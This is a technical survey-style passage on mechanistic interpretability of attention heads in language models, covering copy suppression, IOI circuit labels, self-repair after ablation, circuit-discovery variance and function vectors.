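A label from one task can make a head look stranger or more specialised than it is. In IOI, the negative name mover 10.7 lowers the logit of the right answer, which seems to serve no purpose. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, argue that the head has one main role across all of GPT-2 small's training text. If earlier layers predict a token that has already appeared in the text, the head lowers that token's logit.

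This rule explains the head's behaviour on IOI. The name movers in layer 9 raise the logit of "Mary", which appears earlier in the prompt, so head 10.7 lowers it. "Mary" is the correct answer here, but repeating an earlier word is often a mistake. McDougall and colleagues report that suppression improves the model's calibration, which is how well its probabilities match how often it is right.

The description of head 10.7 as a general suppressor accounts for 76.9% of the head's impact. This is the strongest evidence for a dedicated head in GPT-2 small, because it covers ordinary text instead of one set of templates. The remaining 23.1% could come from a second job, or from suppression that the description captures imperfectly. Elhelo and Geva found that all previously labelled heads, including 10.7, implement further relations, but a general suppressor would match several relations in their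 list even if it had only one job.

Labels can also be too narrow within IOI. Kissane and colleagues studied a signal that travels from layer 5 through the S-inhibition head 8.6 to the name mover 9.9, and how it changes the name mover's attention to the second name in the opening clause. In the Mary and John prompt, that name is "John", and the signal lowers attention to it, as the label suggests. But if the opening is "When John and Mary", the second name is "Mary", and the signal raises attention to it. Both cases fit a broader description than "inhibition", in which the head passes on whether the repeated name came before or after "and", and the name mover uses this to choose a name.

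Some labels are too broad. GPT-2 small has two induction heads in layer 5, 5.1 and 5.5. Kissane and colleagues found that 5.1 mostly performs induction only when at least two tokens match, as when "A B" recurs after an earlier "A B C", while 5.5 needs only one. When they changed real examples so that only one token matched, 5.1's average attention to the token that induction would copy fell from 0.55 to 0.05, but 5.5's remained at 0.43.

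### Two heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Most of this evidence comes from GPT-2 small, a 2019 model. In 2026, Luger and colleagues examined heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku with HeadVis, a tool that displays a head's behaviour over a large sample of ordinary text. They re-examined two heads that earlier work had studied on narrow tasks, and came to opposite conclusions about them.

Earlier work had found that one of them, in an early layer, measures the width of a line of text. At a line break, it attends to the previous line break, and heads in the layer before help it count the characters in between. The model splits years from 1000 to 1999 into two tokens, such as "1" and "776", and on ordinary text the head attends from the second to the first. It also often attends from the end of a long word to its beginning, for example from "ability" to "interpret". These three behaviours covered most of the examples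 that Luger and colleagues saw.

The head seems to handle years separately from lines and words, which counts against describing its behaviours as the single job "attend to the start of the current unit". When the team applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a set of vectors varies most, to the head's queries, keys and outputs, the behaviours formed separate clusters in all three. The team also took a feature for years and looked for other features that the head's query and key weights treat similarly, and the closest were all about years.

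Even a clear label for a head can misstate the limits of its behaviour. When Luger and colleagues tried different years in the same prompt, the head attended strongly only for years from 1000 to 1986. Neither its attention patterns nor the features involved had suggested this limit.

The other head was known for picking the right option in multiple-choice questions. None of the texts that activated it most strongly were multiple-choice questions. It was also active in a sentiment classification task and a dialogue between two speakers. Its OV circuit copied content from the attended token each time. Its QK circuit matched a feature marking some content as relevant with a feature for being about to produce such content, but these features differed between kinds of text.

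Principal component analysis showed a single cloud with no clusters, which did not settle the question, so the team projected the "correct answer" feature through the head's key weights to see which other features the head treats as similar. The closest were also features for relevant content, although these are nearly perpendicular to each other in the residual stream.

Two functions that look unrelated in the residual stream can be one function for a particular head. Suppose the vector (1, 0, 0) marks the correct option in a quiz, (0, 1, 0) marks the correct label in a sentiment task, and the head's key is the sum of the vector's first two numbers. Both markers then give a key of 1, so the QK circuit can't distinguish them, although a later component that reads the residual stream directly could.

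Luger and colleagues' best guess is that the head has one job, to help the model repeat earlier content by identifying what the model is about to mention. They are not fully convinced, because they have examined only a few examples and lack a description precise enough to test on the rest. Their description is close to the broad one that would cover the movers in GPT-2 medium, and it has the same weakness of predicting less than a narrow one.

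A better test of whether a head does several jobs would be to split it into separate heads, one for each behaviour, and check that together they reproduce the original. Luger and colleagues propose this for the line-width head but have not done it. To show that a head does only one job, they would want a description of the job that someone could check against every example in the data.

### Several jobs without superposition

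A head with several jobs might do each of them alone or share some with other heads. Only the second case involves attention superposition.

Suppose a head writes 3u when it finds a year and 3w when it finds a line break, where u and w are perpendicular unit vectors. A later component that reads along u receives 3 for the year and 0 for the line break, so this head's output alone is enough to distinguish them. A neuron that responded to both would write along the same direction each time.

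The high count of polysemantic heads in GPT-2 small is thus compatible with little or no attention superposition. The survey could not have measured superposition, because it deliberately selected features that come mostly from one head. Luger and colleagues have not determined whether the line-width head shares any of its three jobs with other heads.

Kissane and colleagues describe a single-head feature and a multi-head feature in a small two-layer model. The first predicts "board" by induction, and one head accounts for 94% of its variance. The second activates on text inside a question that starts with "Which", and three heads each account for more than 10% of its variance. This pattern fits attention superposition, but the three heads could also be doing the same thing in parallel.

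If a name mover does each of its jobs alone, its output on an IOI prompt contains everything it contributes to moving the name. In that case, the warning against studying one head in isolation does not apply.

### What other jobs mean for a claim about IOI

The patching results on IOI sentences would still be correct if head 9.9 also performed induction on program code. A second job doesn't necessarily distort an ablation either. If that job depends only on the sentence's grammar, the mean ablation that Wang and colleagues used preserves its output, and the measured effect comes from the names.

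A head's other jobs matter when someone uses its label outside the task the label came from. Head 7.9 may be responding to the phrase "just because", so strong activity there doesn't show that the model is suppressing a repeated name. Head 10.2 both copies digits and completes web addresses, so removing it to prevent one would also damage the other.

The damage to other tasks varies with which heads are removed. When Elhelo and Geva removed the name copiers from Pythia-12B, accuracy on other tasks rose from 90% to 92%. When they removed the heads that turn adjectives into comparatives ("big" into "bigger"), accuracy on other tasks fell from 92% to 63%. These figures may understate the side effects, because Elhelo and Geva chose other tasks for which fewer than 15% of the removed heads also implemented the relations needed.

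A head can also follow a rule almost perfectly on controlled prompts even when that rule is a small part of what it does. Luger and colleagues found a third head in Claude 3.5 Haiku that attends from a country to places outside it. They tested it on 185 sentences that each named a country, four of its cities and one foreign city. In 98% of the sentences, the country's name attended more to the foreign city than to any other city. One reason is that, in the head's weights, a country's query pointed away from the keys of its own cities (an average cosine similarity of −0.47) but was almost unrelated to those of other cities (0.01).

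In ordinary text, the pattern was much less clear. Some examples had nothing to do with places, and in others the head attended between places in the same region. One puzzling example did fit the pattern. In a text about a trip to Zambia, the head attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to the word "a". An earlier head had written information about Zambia at that position, so "a" stood for a foreign place. When the team replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", attention to "a" fell from 0.87 to 0.08. The team still thinks it has isolated only part of what the head does with places.

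The IOI sentences are controlled prompts of the same kind, so measuring how much of a head's work is moving names requires ordinary text. Evidence from ordinary text supports describing head 10.7 as a copy suppressor better than it supports describing head 9.6 as a name mover.

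## Whether the same heads do the job on every prompt

Even a head with a single job might not do it on every prompt that requires it. Other heads might do it instead, either because the wording is different or because an experimenter has ablated the usual heads. Wang and colleagues found the latter in GPT-2 small, where ablating all three name movers together reduced the average logit difference by only 5%.

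### What takes over from the name movers

After this ablation, the team again path-patched the direct route from every head to the logits. Heads that had mattered little before were now the main contributors. They labelled eight of these heads backup name movers, excluding heads that already belonged to another class and heads with an effect below 2%, a cut-off they call arbitrary.

In the intact model, these eight heads behave in four different ways. Four of them (9.0, 10.1, 10.6 and 10.10) resemble weaker name movers. Heads 10.2 and 11.9 attend equally to "Mary" and the first "John" and copy both, so they contribute little to the logit difference. Head 11.2 attends more to the first "John", and 9.7 attends to the second. Kissane and colleagues found that head 10.2 also copies digits and completes web addresses, so "backup name mover" is at best a partial description of it.

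The negative name movers changed too, lowering the logit difference less than before, and head 10.7 began to raise it. If 10.7 is a general copy suppressor, we would expect it to suppress less here, because without the name movers in layer 9 there is less of a prediction to suppress.

The table shows how these changes could add up. The two totals match the reported results, but the other numbers are invented.

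| Contribution to the logit difference | Intact model | Name movers ablated |
|---|---|---|
| Name movers | 3.00 | 0 |
| Negative name movers | −1.50 | −0.38 |
| Backup name movers | 0.50 | 2.20 |
| Everything else | 1.56 | 1.56 |
| Total | 3.56 | 3.38 |

The name movers add 3.00 in the intact model, but ablating them lowers the total by only 0.18. Backup heads account for 1.70 of the 2.82 difference. They were not adding this before the ablation, so the ablation understates the name movers' normal work by that amount. The other 1.12 comes from reduced suppression. In the intact model, that suppression cancels part of what the name movers write, so their net contribution there is 3.00 − 1.12 = 1.88. Anyone stating how much a head contributes therefore has to specify whether they mean its direct effect, its net effect in normal operation, or the damage from removing it.

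### How much later components repair

Wang and colleagues suspected that backup heads result from dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of a network so that it learns not to depend on any one of them. But in *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found similar compensation in a 7-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family that was trained without dropout. On each of 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about the sport a baseball player is known for, they replaced the output of an entire attention layer with its output on other prompts, then measured how the direct contributions of all later layers changed.

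When McGrath and colleagues ablated middle layers, later changes restored about 70% of the lost logit. At that rate, ablating a layer that directly adds 2 to the answer's logit would lower that logit by only 0.6. Some of the repair came from a later attention layer that contributed more. The rest came from late MLPs, which normally lower the logit of the model's top prediction and now lowered it less. The later the ablated layer was, the more of the repair came from the MLPs, which accounted for nearly all of it by layer 23 of 32. Because McGrath and colleagues ablated whole layers, their results don't show which heads take over or whether the same ones do so on every prompt.

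In 2024, Rushing and Nanda, in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, ablated single heads on ordinary text instead of factual prompts. They define

self-repair = change in the correct token's logit − change in the head's direct effect

If a head directly adds 0.5 to a logit and removing it lowers that logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Researchers found self-repair for many late heads in models of several families, including Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama. For most of these heads it was incomplete on average, but it varied widely from token to token. Some tokens showed no repair, while on others the repair exceeded the loss and the model predicted better without the head. An ablation result therefore cannot be corrected by a fixed percentage.

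Part of this repair does not involve any component taking over. Before the model computes its logits, layer normalisation divides the residual vector by a factor S that grows with the vector's length. Removing a head whose output points the same way as the rest of the vector makes the vector shorter, so the new factor S′ is smaller and everything that remains counts for more:

change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

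Suppose the original logit is 10, the head contributes 0.5, and S/S′ is 1.02. The logit then changes by 0.02 × 10 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.31, instead of −0.5, even if no later head or MLP responds. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this rescaling makes up for about 30% of a head's direct effect on average in many layers, though they treat the figure as a rough guide. The rescaling should matter less for the logit difference on IOI prompts. If the other components leave a difference of 2 between the names, enlarging it by 2% adds only 0.04.

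They also traced part of the repair to individual MLP neurons that normally cancel some of a head's output but cancel less when the head is ablated. When one head of Llama-7B was ablated, a single neuron among the 11,008 in the last MLP often made up for at least 10% of the head's direct effect. The neurons responsible varied between prompts. For a head in Pythia-160M, no neuron ranked in the top ten for repair on more than 16% of the tokens examined.

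### Backup heads without an ablation

Rushing and Nanda observed that, on more varied text, the backup name movers of the IOI circuit moved names while the main name movers were still in place. The backup heads also started moving names when the researchers gave them the residual stream that the main name movers normally read. "Backup" therefore describes what these heads do on IOI prompts, and more heads can move a name than do so on a given prompt.

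To explain this, Rushing and Nanda suggest that the residual stream contains a signal that a name needs to be moved. The first head able to move the name responds to the signal and removes it, so later heads stay inactive. Ablating that first head leaves the signal in place, so a later head responds. They present this as speculation, and it may hold for only some functions. For example, previous token heads and induction heads do not seem to have replacements, though that observation is anecdotal.

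Ablation can still find circuits despite self-repair, because a few heads usually matter so much more than the others that they stand out even after losing part of their measured effect. The selection is less reliable near the cut-off, where a study may leave out a head that has good replacements and include a less important one that has none. Path patching the direct route to the logits avoids the self-repair problem for the last heads in a circuit, because it holds the later heads fixed.

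### Prompts on which the algorithm should fail

The IOI algorithm eliminates the repeated name, so it has no answer when both names are repeated. Wang and colleagues tested the full model on such prompts, and it usually still chose the right name. Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues tested the circuit as well in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024). Their DoubleIO prompts add a second mention of the right name, for example by inserting "Mary was happy" just before John gives the drink. TripleIO prompts add a third.

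| Prompts | Full model | Original circuit | Circuit found on these prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard IOI | 3.48 | 3.12 | 3.12 |
| DoubleIO | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.62 |
| TripleIO | 1.23 | 3.17 | 0.97 |

The numbers are average logit differences. On TripleIO prompts, the original circuit's margin for the right name is 2.6 times the full model's, which is odd because the circuit is meant to be part of that model.

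Nainani and colleagues traced the high score to the way researchers test circuits, which is to mean-ablate every route outside the circuit. Standard prompts repeat only "John", so the original circuit has a route for the signal that "John" is repeated but none for a similar signal about "Mary". On a DoubleIO prompt, the test therefore removes the signal that "Mary" is also repeated. The S-inhibition heads receive only the signal about "John", and the name movers copy "Mary". The team calls this "S2 Hacking", after the label S2 for the second mention of "John". It happens only when researchers isolate the circuit, so it cannot explain how the full model solves these prompts.

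In the full model, the S-inhibition head 8.6 attends about equally to the second "John" and the second "Mary", but in the isolated circuit it attends more than twice as much to "John". Two other S-inhibition heads, 7.3 and 7.9, attend much more to "John" than to "Mary" even in the full model, which may be why the model still tends to answer correctly.

To find out what the full model does, the team repeated the path patching on the new prompts. They found all 26 heads of the original circuit again and no additional name movers. The original 110 connections make up 92% of the DoubleIO circuit, which adds only 10 more, and 85% of the TripleIO circuit, which adds 20. The added connections carry information about the extra mentions of "Mary" to the previous token and duplicate token heads. They make the answer worse because they lead the S-inhibition heads to suppress "Mary" too.

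This is good evidence that GPT-2 small uses the same heads on all three kinds of prompt, although the new circuits reproduce only 77% and 79% of the full model's logit difference and other heads may supply some of the rest. The evidence that it uses a fixed algorithm is weaker. When both names are repeated, the heads pass on competing signals instead of eliminating one name and keeping the other, and the result depends partly on the order of the names. The full model's logit difference on DoubleIO prompts was about 2.8 when "Mary" came first and 1.2 when "John" did. The previous token head 2.2 may contribute to this gap, since it gives about twice as much attention to whichever name comes first.

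### Searches that find different circuits

Wang and colleagues and Nainani and colleagues selected heads largely by hand. Many newer studies use software that scores every connection between components and keeps the highest-scoring ones. The resulting circuits often differ from one run to the next. Researchers usually measure the overlap between two circuits by dividing the number of connections they share by the number that appear in either one. If two circuits have 100 connections each and share 80, their overlap is 80/120, or 0.67.

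In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) argue that researchers should treat such a circuit as an estimate from a sample, with a margin of error. In GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B, a 2024 model, they varied the prompts, the wording, the kind of intervention and the search settings. The circuits were unstable under nearly all of these changes.

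Some of the instability comes from the model itself. For IOI in GPT-2 small, Méloux and colleagues computed the exact effect of every connection on each prompt separately, without the usual approximations. The effects still varied a lot between prompts of the same kind. This variation is real, because a connection's effect has one definite value for a given pair of prompts. The model may still use the same mechanism on every prompt, with the same heads contributing more on some prompts than on others.

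The search then adds more noise, because a cut-off turns small differences in score into differences in which connections the circuit includes. With a cut-off of 0.100, a connection that averages 0.101 on one sample of prompts and 0.099 on another belongs to the first circuit but not the second. Exact effects also take too long to compute in large models, so most methods estimate them from gradients, which indicate how much the output would respond to a tiny change in an activation.

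Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, show that the standard estimate can weight these gradients badly. It tracks an activation as the input changes in small steps from one prompt to another, and averages the gradients over the steps. Suppose the activation rises by 0.9 in the first of two steps, where the gradient is 1, and by 0.1 in the second, where it is 5. The standard method multiplies the total rise of 1.0 by the average gradient of 3 and gets 3. Weighting each gradient by the activation's change in that step gives 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 5 = 1.4, a better estimate of the effect. With this correction, circuits from different samples of the same prompts overlapped at least as much as before.

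But the team also found differences between templates that do not look like noise. They extracted a separate circuit for each of 1,000 prompts in a task where GPT-2 small has to choose a singular or plural verb. The templates fell into two groups, and circuits overlapped substantially within each group but hardly at all between them. They report that circuits also depended on the template for IOI and for a task about years, in both GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M. They conclude that finding a single circuit for a whole task may not be feasible, because a task can take countless forms.

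### Different circuits that do the same thing

Low overlap between two circuits does not settle whether they work differently. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) tested this on a copying task. Each prompt contains five random words followed by a sixth, then ten unrelated words, then the first five again. The model has to give the sixth word, as an induction head would. The researchers changed only how common the words were in the model's training text, using four frequency bands and a mixed control condition. They extracted three circuits per condition in each of five Pythia models, ranging from 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, for a total of 75 circuits.

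The circuits for rare and common words had different connections, and those for rarer words were larger. However, the connections found only with rare words helped across all frequency bands, whereas they should help mainly with rare words if the differences reflected separate mechanisms. A core of connections shared by most bands alone recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance in every model except the smallest. Activations from one band also worked in place of those from another. Repeated extractions within a single band gave different circuits too, so much of the difference between bands could arise without any change in word frequency.

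To check that their analysis could detect separate mechanisms, Bayat Makou and colleagues also trained small transformers on a task with two rules. One cue meant the model should copy from the prompt, and another meant it should answer from memory. In six of these models, ablation confirmed that the two rules relied on different components, and the same analysis correctly detected a difference. The copying result is narrower than the paper's title suggests, because the prompts all had the same structure and the team did not look for specialisation at particular positions or inside components.

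The two 2026 studies are compatible. Changing the template changes where the relevant words are and how they relate to each other, so the model may need different connections. Replacing common words with rare ones leaves those positions and relations the same. To show that two templates use different mechanisms, it would help to run each template's circuit on the other's prompts, and to compare how much circuits differ between templates with how much they differ between repeated searches on one template.

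All these overlaps are between sets of connections, so they can exaggerate how much the heads change. Pythia-160M has 144 heads but over 11,000 connections between its components. If a name mover relies mainly on one S-inhibition head in one template and on another in the next, the connections differ even though the name mover is the same. Bayat Makou and colleagues cite a related finding by Franco and colleagues (2026) that a name mover kept its general role across IOI templates but received and used different signals. A head can therefore do the same job on many prompts while belonging to different circuits.

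### Copying names in Qwen3-8B

The evidence so far comes mostly from small models and from tasks with a fixed grammatical pattern. *Late Attention Layers Alone Can Copy Entity Tokens* (He, Liu and colleagues, September 2026) studied name copying in Qwen3-8B-Base, a 2025 model with 36 layers of 32 heads each. It used 100 names, half one token long and half two, in five templates. One template states that Einstein is a friend and asks for the friend's name. Another lists an apple, a mouse, Einstein and a flute, and asks which is a person.

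Their first method tests whether a group of consecutive layers is *sufficient* to fetch the name:

1. Run the prompt up to the start of the chosen group, and store the vector at the name's position.
2. Make this vector available only while the group runs, and store the resulting vector at the last position of the prompt.
3. Insert that second vector into a run on a prompt with a different word in place of the name, just after the group, and let the model finish.

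In this setup, the last position can obtain the name only from the chosen layers. Groups of 8, 10 or 12 layers in the first half of the model never produced the name, but groups in the second half often did. With 8 layers, success peaked around layer 20, collapsed around layer 24 and partly recovered towards the end. The longest groups came close to full success. The team infers that two separate sets of late layers fetch the name, separated by less useful layers.

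The second method tests whether layers are *necessary*. It sets the attention from one position to another to zero after the softmax, leaving attention to all other positions unchanged. Blocking access to the name in 8 consecutive layers did little harm in the first half of the model. In the second half it caused many errors, especially just past the middle and at the end. The exception was near layer 24, where blocking had almost no effect in four of the five templates. Both methods point to the same two sets of layers.

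"Sufficient" has a restricted meaning here. For the first method, He and colleagues used only one-token names and four templates, and they excluded cases where the model already failed once the other words in the prompt could no longer attend to the name. They also counted an answer as correct if it referred to the right person in different words. The early layers also contribute something. When the team let layers outside the group attend to the name's position, success generally rose, even though that position held an unrelated name for those layers.

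The words around the name helped the model copy it exactly. When the team blocked those words from attending to the name but let the last position attend to it, the model often gave another form of the name, such as "George" for "Orwell" or "J. R. R. Tolkien" for "Tolkien". This resembles the separation between copying tokens and copying meanings that Feucht and colleagues found in individual heads.

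In two templates the damage was worse, and the model often gave a wrong name or no name. For example, when asked to pick the person from a list that included Nobel, it answered "Mouse". In these templates, the last position also attended much less to the name in the late layers. Restoring that attention made the model name the right person again in almost every case. Letting the surrounding words attend to the name in only two layers, such as 5 and 6, also improved exact copying considerably.

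One possible explanation is that the surrounding words store a copy of the name, which the last position then reads. To test this, the researchers blocked the last position's attention to the name itself and left its attention to the other words intact. Nearly all answers were wrong, so the surrounding words mostly help the model find and read the name rather than storing a copy of it, much as the S-inhibition heads steer the name movers in GPT-2 small. In a partial exception, adding a fitting description such as "a physicist" after "Einstein" produced more correct answers with the name blocked, but a wrong profession or the phrase "a human" produced little or no improvement.

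These experiments show that the same regions of one model fetch names in several differently worded prompts. But a group of eight layers contains 256 heads, so the results don't establish whether the same heads are responsible each time. A few name movers could fetch the name on every prompt, or different heads in the same layers could fetch it for different templates.

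## Whether a head's output carries its function into another prompt

In the Qwen3-8B experiments, He, Liu and colleagues moved a vector from one prompt into another and checked whether a name came with it. A head's output may also contain information about which item to pick or which operation to perform. Transferring the name "Mary" to a new prompt is therefore not the same as transferring the ability to copy names.

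### Value, selection and function

Take two IOI prompts with the same wording but different names:

- Source: "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" (answer: "Mary")
- Target: "When Tom and Alice went to the store, Tom gave a drink to" (answer: "Alice")

The order of the names also differs, with the repeated name second in the source prompt and first in the target. Suppose we record the output a head produces at the end of the source prompt and insert it at the end of the target prompt.

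In the source prompt, a name mover's output is roughly a · W_OV x, where x is the vector at "Mary" and a is the attention weight on it. This product is computed before the patch, so the patch carries a *value*, which is just a vector that raises the logit of "Mary". Inserted into the target prompt, the vector promotes "Mary" there too, although that prompt doesn't contain the name.

The S-inhibition heads, which steer the name movers' attention, mostly signal the position of the name to avoid. In the source prompt, that is the second name. The second name in the target prompt is "Alice", so the patched signal pushes the name movers towards "Tom", which they copy. The patch transfers the choice of which position to copy from, but the name itself comes from the target prompt.

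The copying function is in the matrix W_OV, which is the same for both prompts and is not part of any activation. An activation could at most encode an operation for later components to perform, such as "give the name that occurs only once". In the target prompt, that operation would produce "Alice", the answer the model already gives.

| What the patch carries | Answer it favours in the target |
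|---|---|
| A value ("Mary") | "Mary" |
| A selection (avoid the second name) | "Tom" |
| A request for the IOI operation | "Alice", as without the patch |

Patching between two IOI prompts therefore cannot show whether an operation transfers. The target prompt has to require a different operation, or none in particular. In the translation experiment of Feucht and colleagues, which met this condition, patching moved the value (a word's meaning) but not the operation (translating into Italian).

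### Two signals in the S-inhibition heads

Wang and colleagues tested what information GPT-2 small's four S-inhibition heads pass on by replacing their outputs with outputs from altered sentences. They distinguish a position signal (where the repeated name first occurred) from a token signal (which name it is). The table uses the Mary and John prompt as an example of the target, but the logit differences are averages over many IOI sentences. A positive value means the right name has the higher logit on average.

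| Example source for the S-inhibition outputs | Position to avoid | Name to avoid | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mary and John …, John gave (no change) | second | John | 3.55 |
| Alice and Tom …, Tom gave | second | Tom | 2.45 |
| John and Mary …, Mary gave | second | Mary | 1.77 |
| John and Mary …, John gave | first | John | −0.99 |
| Tom and Alice …, Tom gave | first | Tom | −1.96 |
| Mary and John …, Mary gave | first | Mary | −3.16 |

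The two signals roughly add up:

logit difference ≈ 2.31 P + 0.99 T

P is 1 if the position signal is right for the target and −1 if it is inverted. T is 1 for the right name, 0 for an unrelated name and −1 for the other name in the sentence. The position signal has more than twice the weight of the name signal. The formula's average error is 7% of the original logit difference. For the last row, it gives −3.30 instead of −3.16.

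The rows with Tom and Alice provide the best evidence of transfer. Neither source shares a name with the target, and the two differ only in the order of the names, so each is a control for the other. Changing the order moves the logit difference by 4.41, enough to reverse the model's average preference. The heads' outputs can therefore determine which name the model favors, even in a sentence with entirely different names. But source and target come from the same template, so this shows transfer only between closely related prompts.

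The position signal does not give an absolute position. When Wang and colleagues patched in outputs from sentences with a longer opening but the same distance between the two mentions of the repeated name, the logit difference stayed almost the same (3.56 before and 3.57 after). They expect that the signal encodes this distance. Kissane and colleagues later described the signal as indicating whether the name came before or after "and", which would fit the result equally well.

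The duplicate token and induction heads supply the position signal. Patching them from sentences with an altered signal lowered the logit difference at least 88% as much as patching the S-inhibition heads did. Patching them from sentences with different names in the same places had less than 8% of that effect. The S-inhibition heads probably get the name itself from the second "John", which they attend to.

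### Heads whose outputs carry a task

A language model can often infer a task from a few examples in its prompt. After "hot: cold, big: small, clean:", it will give "dirty". Researchers call this in-context learning. Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, looked for heads that pass on which task the examples demonstrate:

1. Run the model on many prompts for one task, such as giving antonyms, and average each head's output at the last token.
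2. Shuffle the answers in the examples so that they no longer follow a rule.
3. Run the model on a shuffled prompt, replace one head's output with its average from step 1, and record how much the probability of the right answer rises.
4. Average this rise over many prompts and tasks, and select the heads with the largest averages.
5. For each task, add up the selected heads' average outputs. The sum is the task's *function vector*.

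The team then added the function vector to the residual stream at the last token of a different prompt. They built the vector from 10 of the 448 heads in GPT-J, an open 6-billion-parameter model from 2021, and from 100 of the 5,120 heads in Llama 2 70B. The table gives average accuracy over six tasks, counting only questions that the model answers correctly when given ten proper examples.

| Model and added vector | Shuffled examples | No examples |
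|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, nothing added | 39.1% | 5.5% |
| GPT-J, average residual vector for the task | 79.5% | 9.5% |
| GPT-J, function vector | 90.8% | 57.5% |
| Llama 2 70B, nothing added | 52.3% | 8.2% |
| Llama 2 70B, function vector | 96.5% | 83.8% |

The vectors also worked in ordinary sentences. With the antonym vector, GPT-J completed "When I think of x, I usually" with the antonym of x 61.1% of the time, up from 0% without it. With the English-to-French vector, it continued 'The word "daily" means' with "tous les jours". Merely disturbing the model would not produce antonyms with one vector and French with the other.

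Todd and colleagues tested whether function vectors work by raising the logits of likely answers, such as the names of capital cities. They built new vectors that favour the same top 100 words as the originals. The new antonym vector reached only 4.8% accuracy, compared with 48.2% for the original, but the new country-to-capital vector still reached 58.1%, compared with 83.2%. Function vectors also had much less effect when added in the late layers, which suggests that a function vector specifies an operation that the weights of later layers carry out.

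Some function vectors can be combined. For example, adding the vector for copying the last country in a list to the vector for naming the first country's capital, then subtracting the vector for copying the first country, gives a vector for naming the last country's capital. This combined vector reached 60% accuracy, compared with 15% for the function vector extracted from examples of that task. For translating the last word of a list into French, however, a combined vector reached 6%, compared with 16% for the extracted vector.

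In the same month, Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, extracted tasks without selecting any heads. Their prompts looked like "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Corn →". To get a vector that depended on the examples but not the question, they replaced "Corn" with a dummy such as "Plum" and stored the whole residual vector at the final arrow after a middle layer. They then ran the model on "Corn →" alone and overwrote the vector at the arrow with the stored one. If the stored vector held an answer instead of a task, the model would give the colour of a plum.

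Across 18 tasks and seven models with 2.8 to 30 billion parameters, this patch preserved about 80 to 90% of the accuracy that the models reach with the examples in the prompt. Without the patch, they reached only 10 to 20%. These figures don't show that task vectors work better than function vectors, because the two studies used different tasks and scoring, and because Hendel and colleagues replaced the vector at the last token while Todd and colleagues added to it.

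Hendel and colleagues also inserted a task vector into prompts whose examples demonstrated a different task. When the examples put verbs into the past tense and the vector was for "-ing" forms, the model produced the "-ing" form 95% of the time. In two other pairs of tasks, it performed the vector's task 77% and 78% of the time. So a residual vector can override the task shown in the examples, at least if it replaces everything at that position.

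How the model builds a task vector is still unclear. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) conjectures that it is a weighted sum of the examples in the prompt. *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (2025) reports function vectors from newer models, using 16 to 80 heads depending on the model's size. These vectors seem to capture much the same information as task vectors, and both tend to work only at the colon just before an answer. In Google's Gemma 3 models, though, the researchers could not get function vectors to induce a task in a prompt without examples.

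The set of heads that carries a task may not be unique either. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) selects heads by how far their outputs on a task deviate from a predicted average. In one comparison, labelled "language", its 10 heads and the 10 selected by Todd and colleagues' method had only 2 in common, yet both sets had a best transfer score of 0.40.

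### Function-vector heads and induction heads

Induction heads, the older explanation of in-context learning, attend to earlier examples in a similar way. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) compared how much the two kinds of head matter in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They ranked every head twice, by how strongly it shows the induction pattern on repeated random tokens and by its effect in the test of Todd and colleagues, then took the top 2% on each ranking.

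In seven of the models the two sets had no head in common, and in the others the overlap was 5 to 15%. The lack of overlap means little for the smallest model, because 2% of its 48 heads is a single head. The two rankings are still related. In most models, the typical function-vector head ranked above 90 to 95% of all heads on induction, and the typical induction head ranked similarly high on function-vector score.

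This relation can make ablation results misleading. When Yin and Steinhardt ablated the top induction heads, accuracy on in-context tasks fell more than when they ablated random heads. But some of the ablated heads were also function-vector heads. In models with more than a billion parameters, when they spared the top 2% of function-vector heads, ablating induction heads lowered accuracy about as little as ablating random heads. Ablating function-vector heads while sparing the top induction heads still lowered accuracy substantially.

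The result depends on the measure. Earlier work defined in-context learning as how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. On that measure, induction heads mattered more than function-vector heads in all but the smallest models, although the gap narrowed as models grew.

Yin and Steinhardt also followed heads through training. Many heads that ended up carrying function vectors started out as induction heads, and none changed in the opposite direction. As with head 4.6 of the small Pythia model, a head's role can depend on when in training it is examined.

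### Heads that cause a behaviour and heads that encode a concept

If a function vector stands for a concept such as "antonym", it should be similar whether the examples are in English or French, and whether the questions are open or multiple-choice. Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) tested this in *Causality ≠ Invariance* on four Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 72 billion parameters, using seven concepts in three formats: open questions in English, open questions in another language, and multiple choice.

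Question format shaped the function vectors more than the concept did. Vectors for the same concept were nearly perpendicular when one came from open questions and the other from multiple-choice questions. In Llama 3.1 70B, vectors from the same type of question had an average cosine similarity of 0.90, even when the concepts differed.

The team then searched for heads that do encode the concept regardless of format. For each head, they measured how similar its outputs were for every pair of prompts, then correlated these similarities with a table that has a 1 for pairs with the same concept and a 0 for all others. A high correlation means that a head gives similar outputs for antonym prompts in any format. The team summed the outputs of the top heads to get a *concept vector*.

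| Model | Shared heads among the top 5 | Top 20 | Top 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0 | 1 | 28 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0 | 4 | 39 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0 | 1 | 13 |

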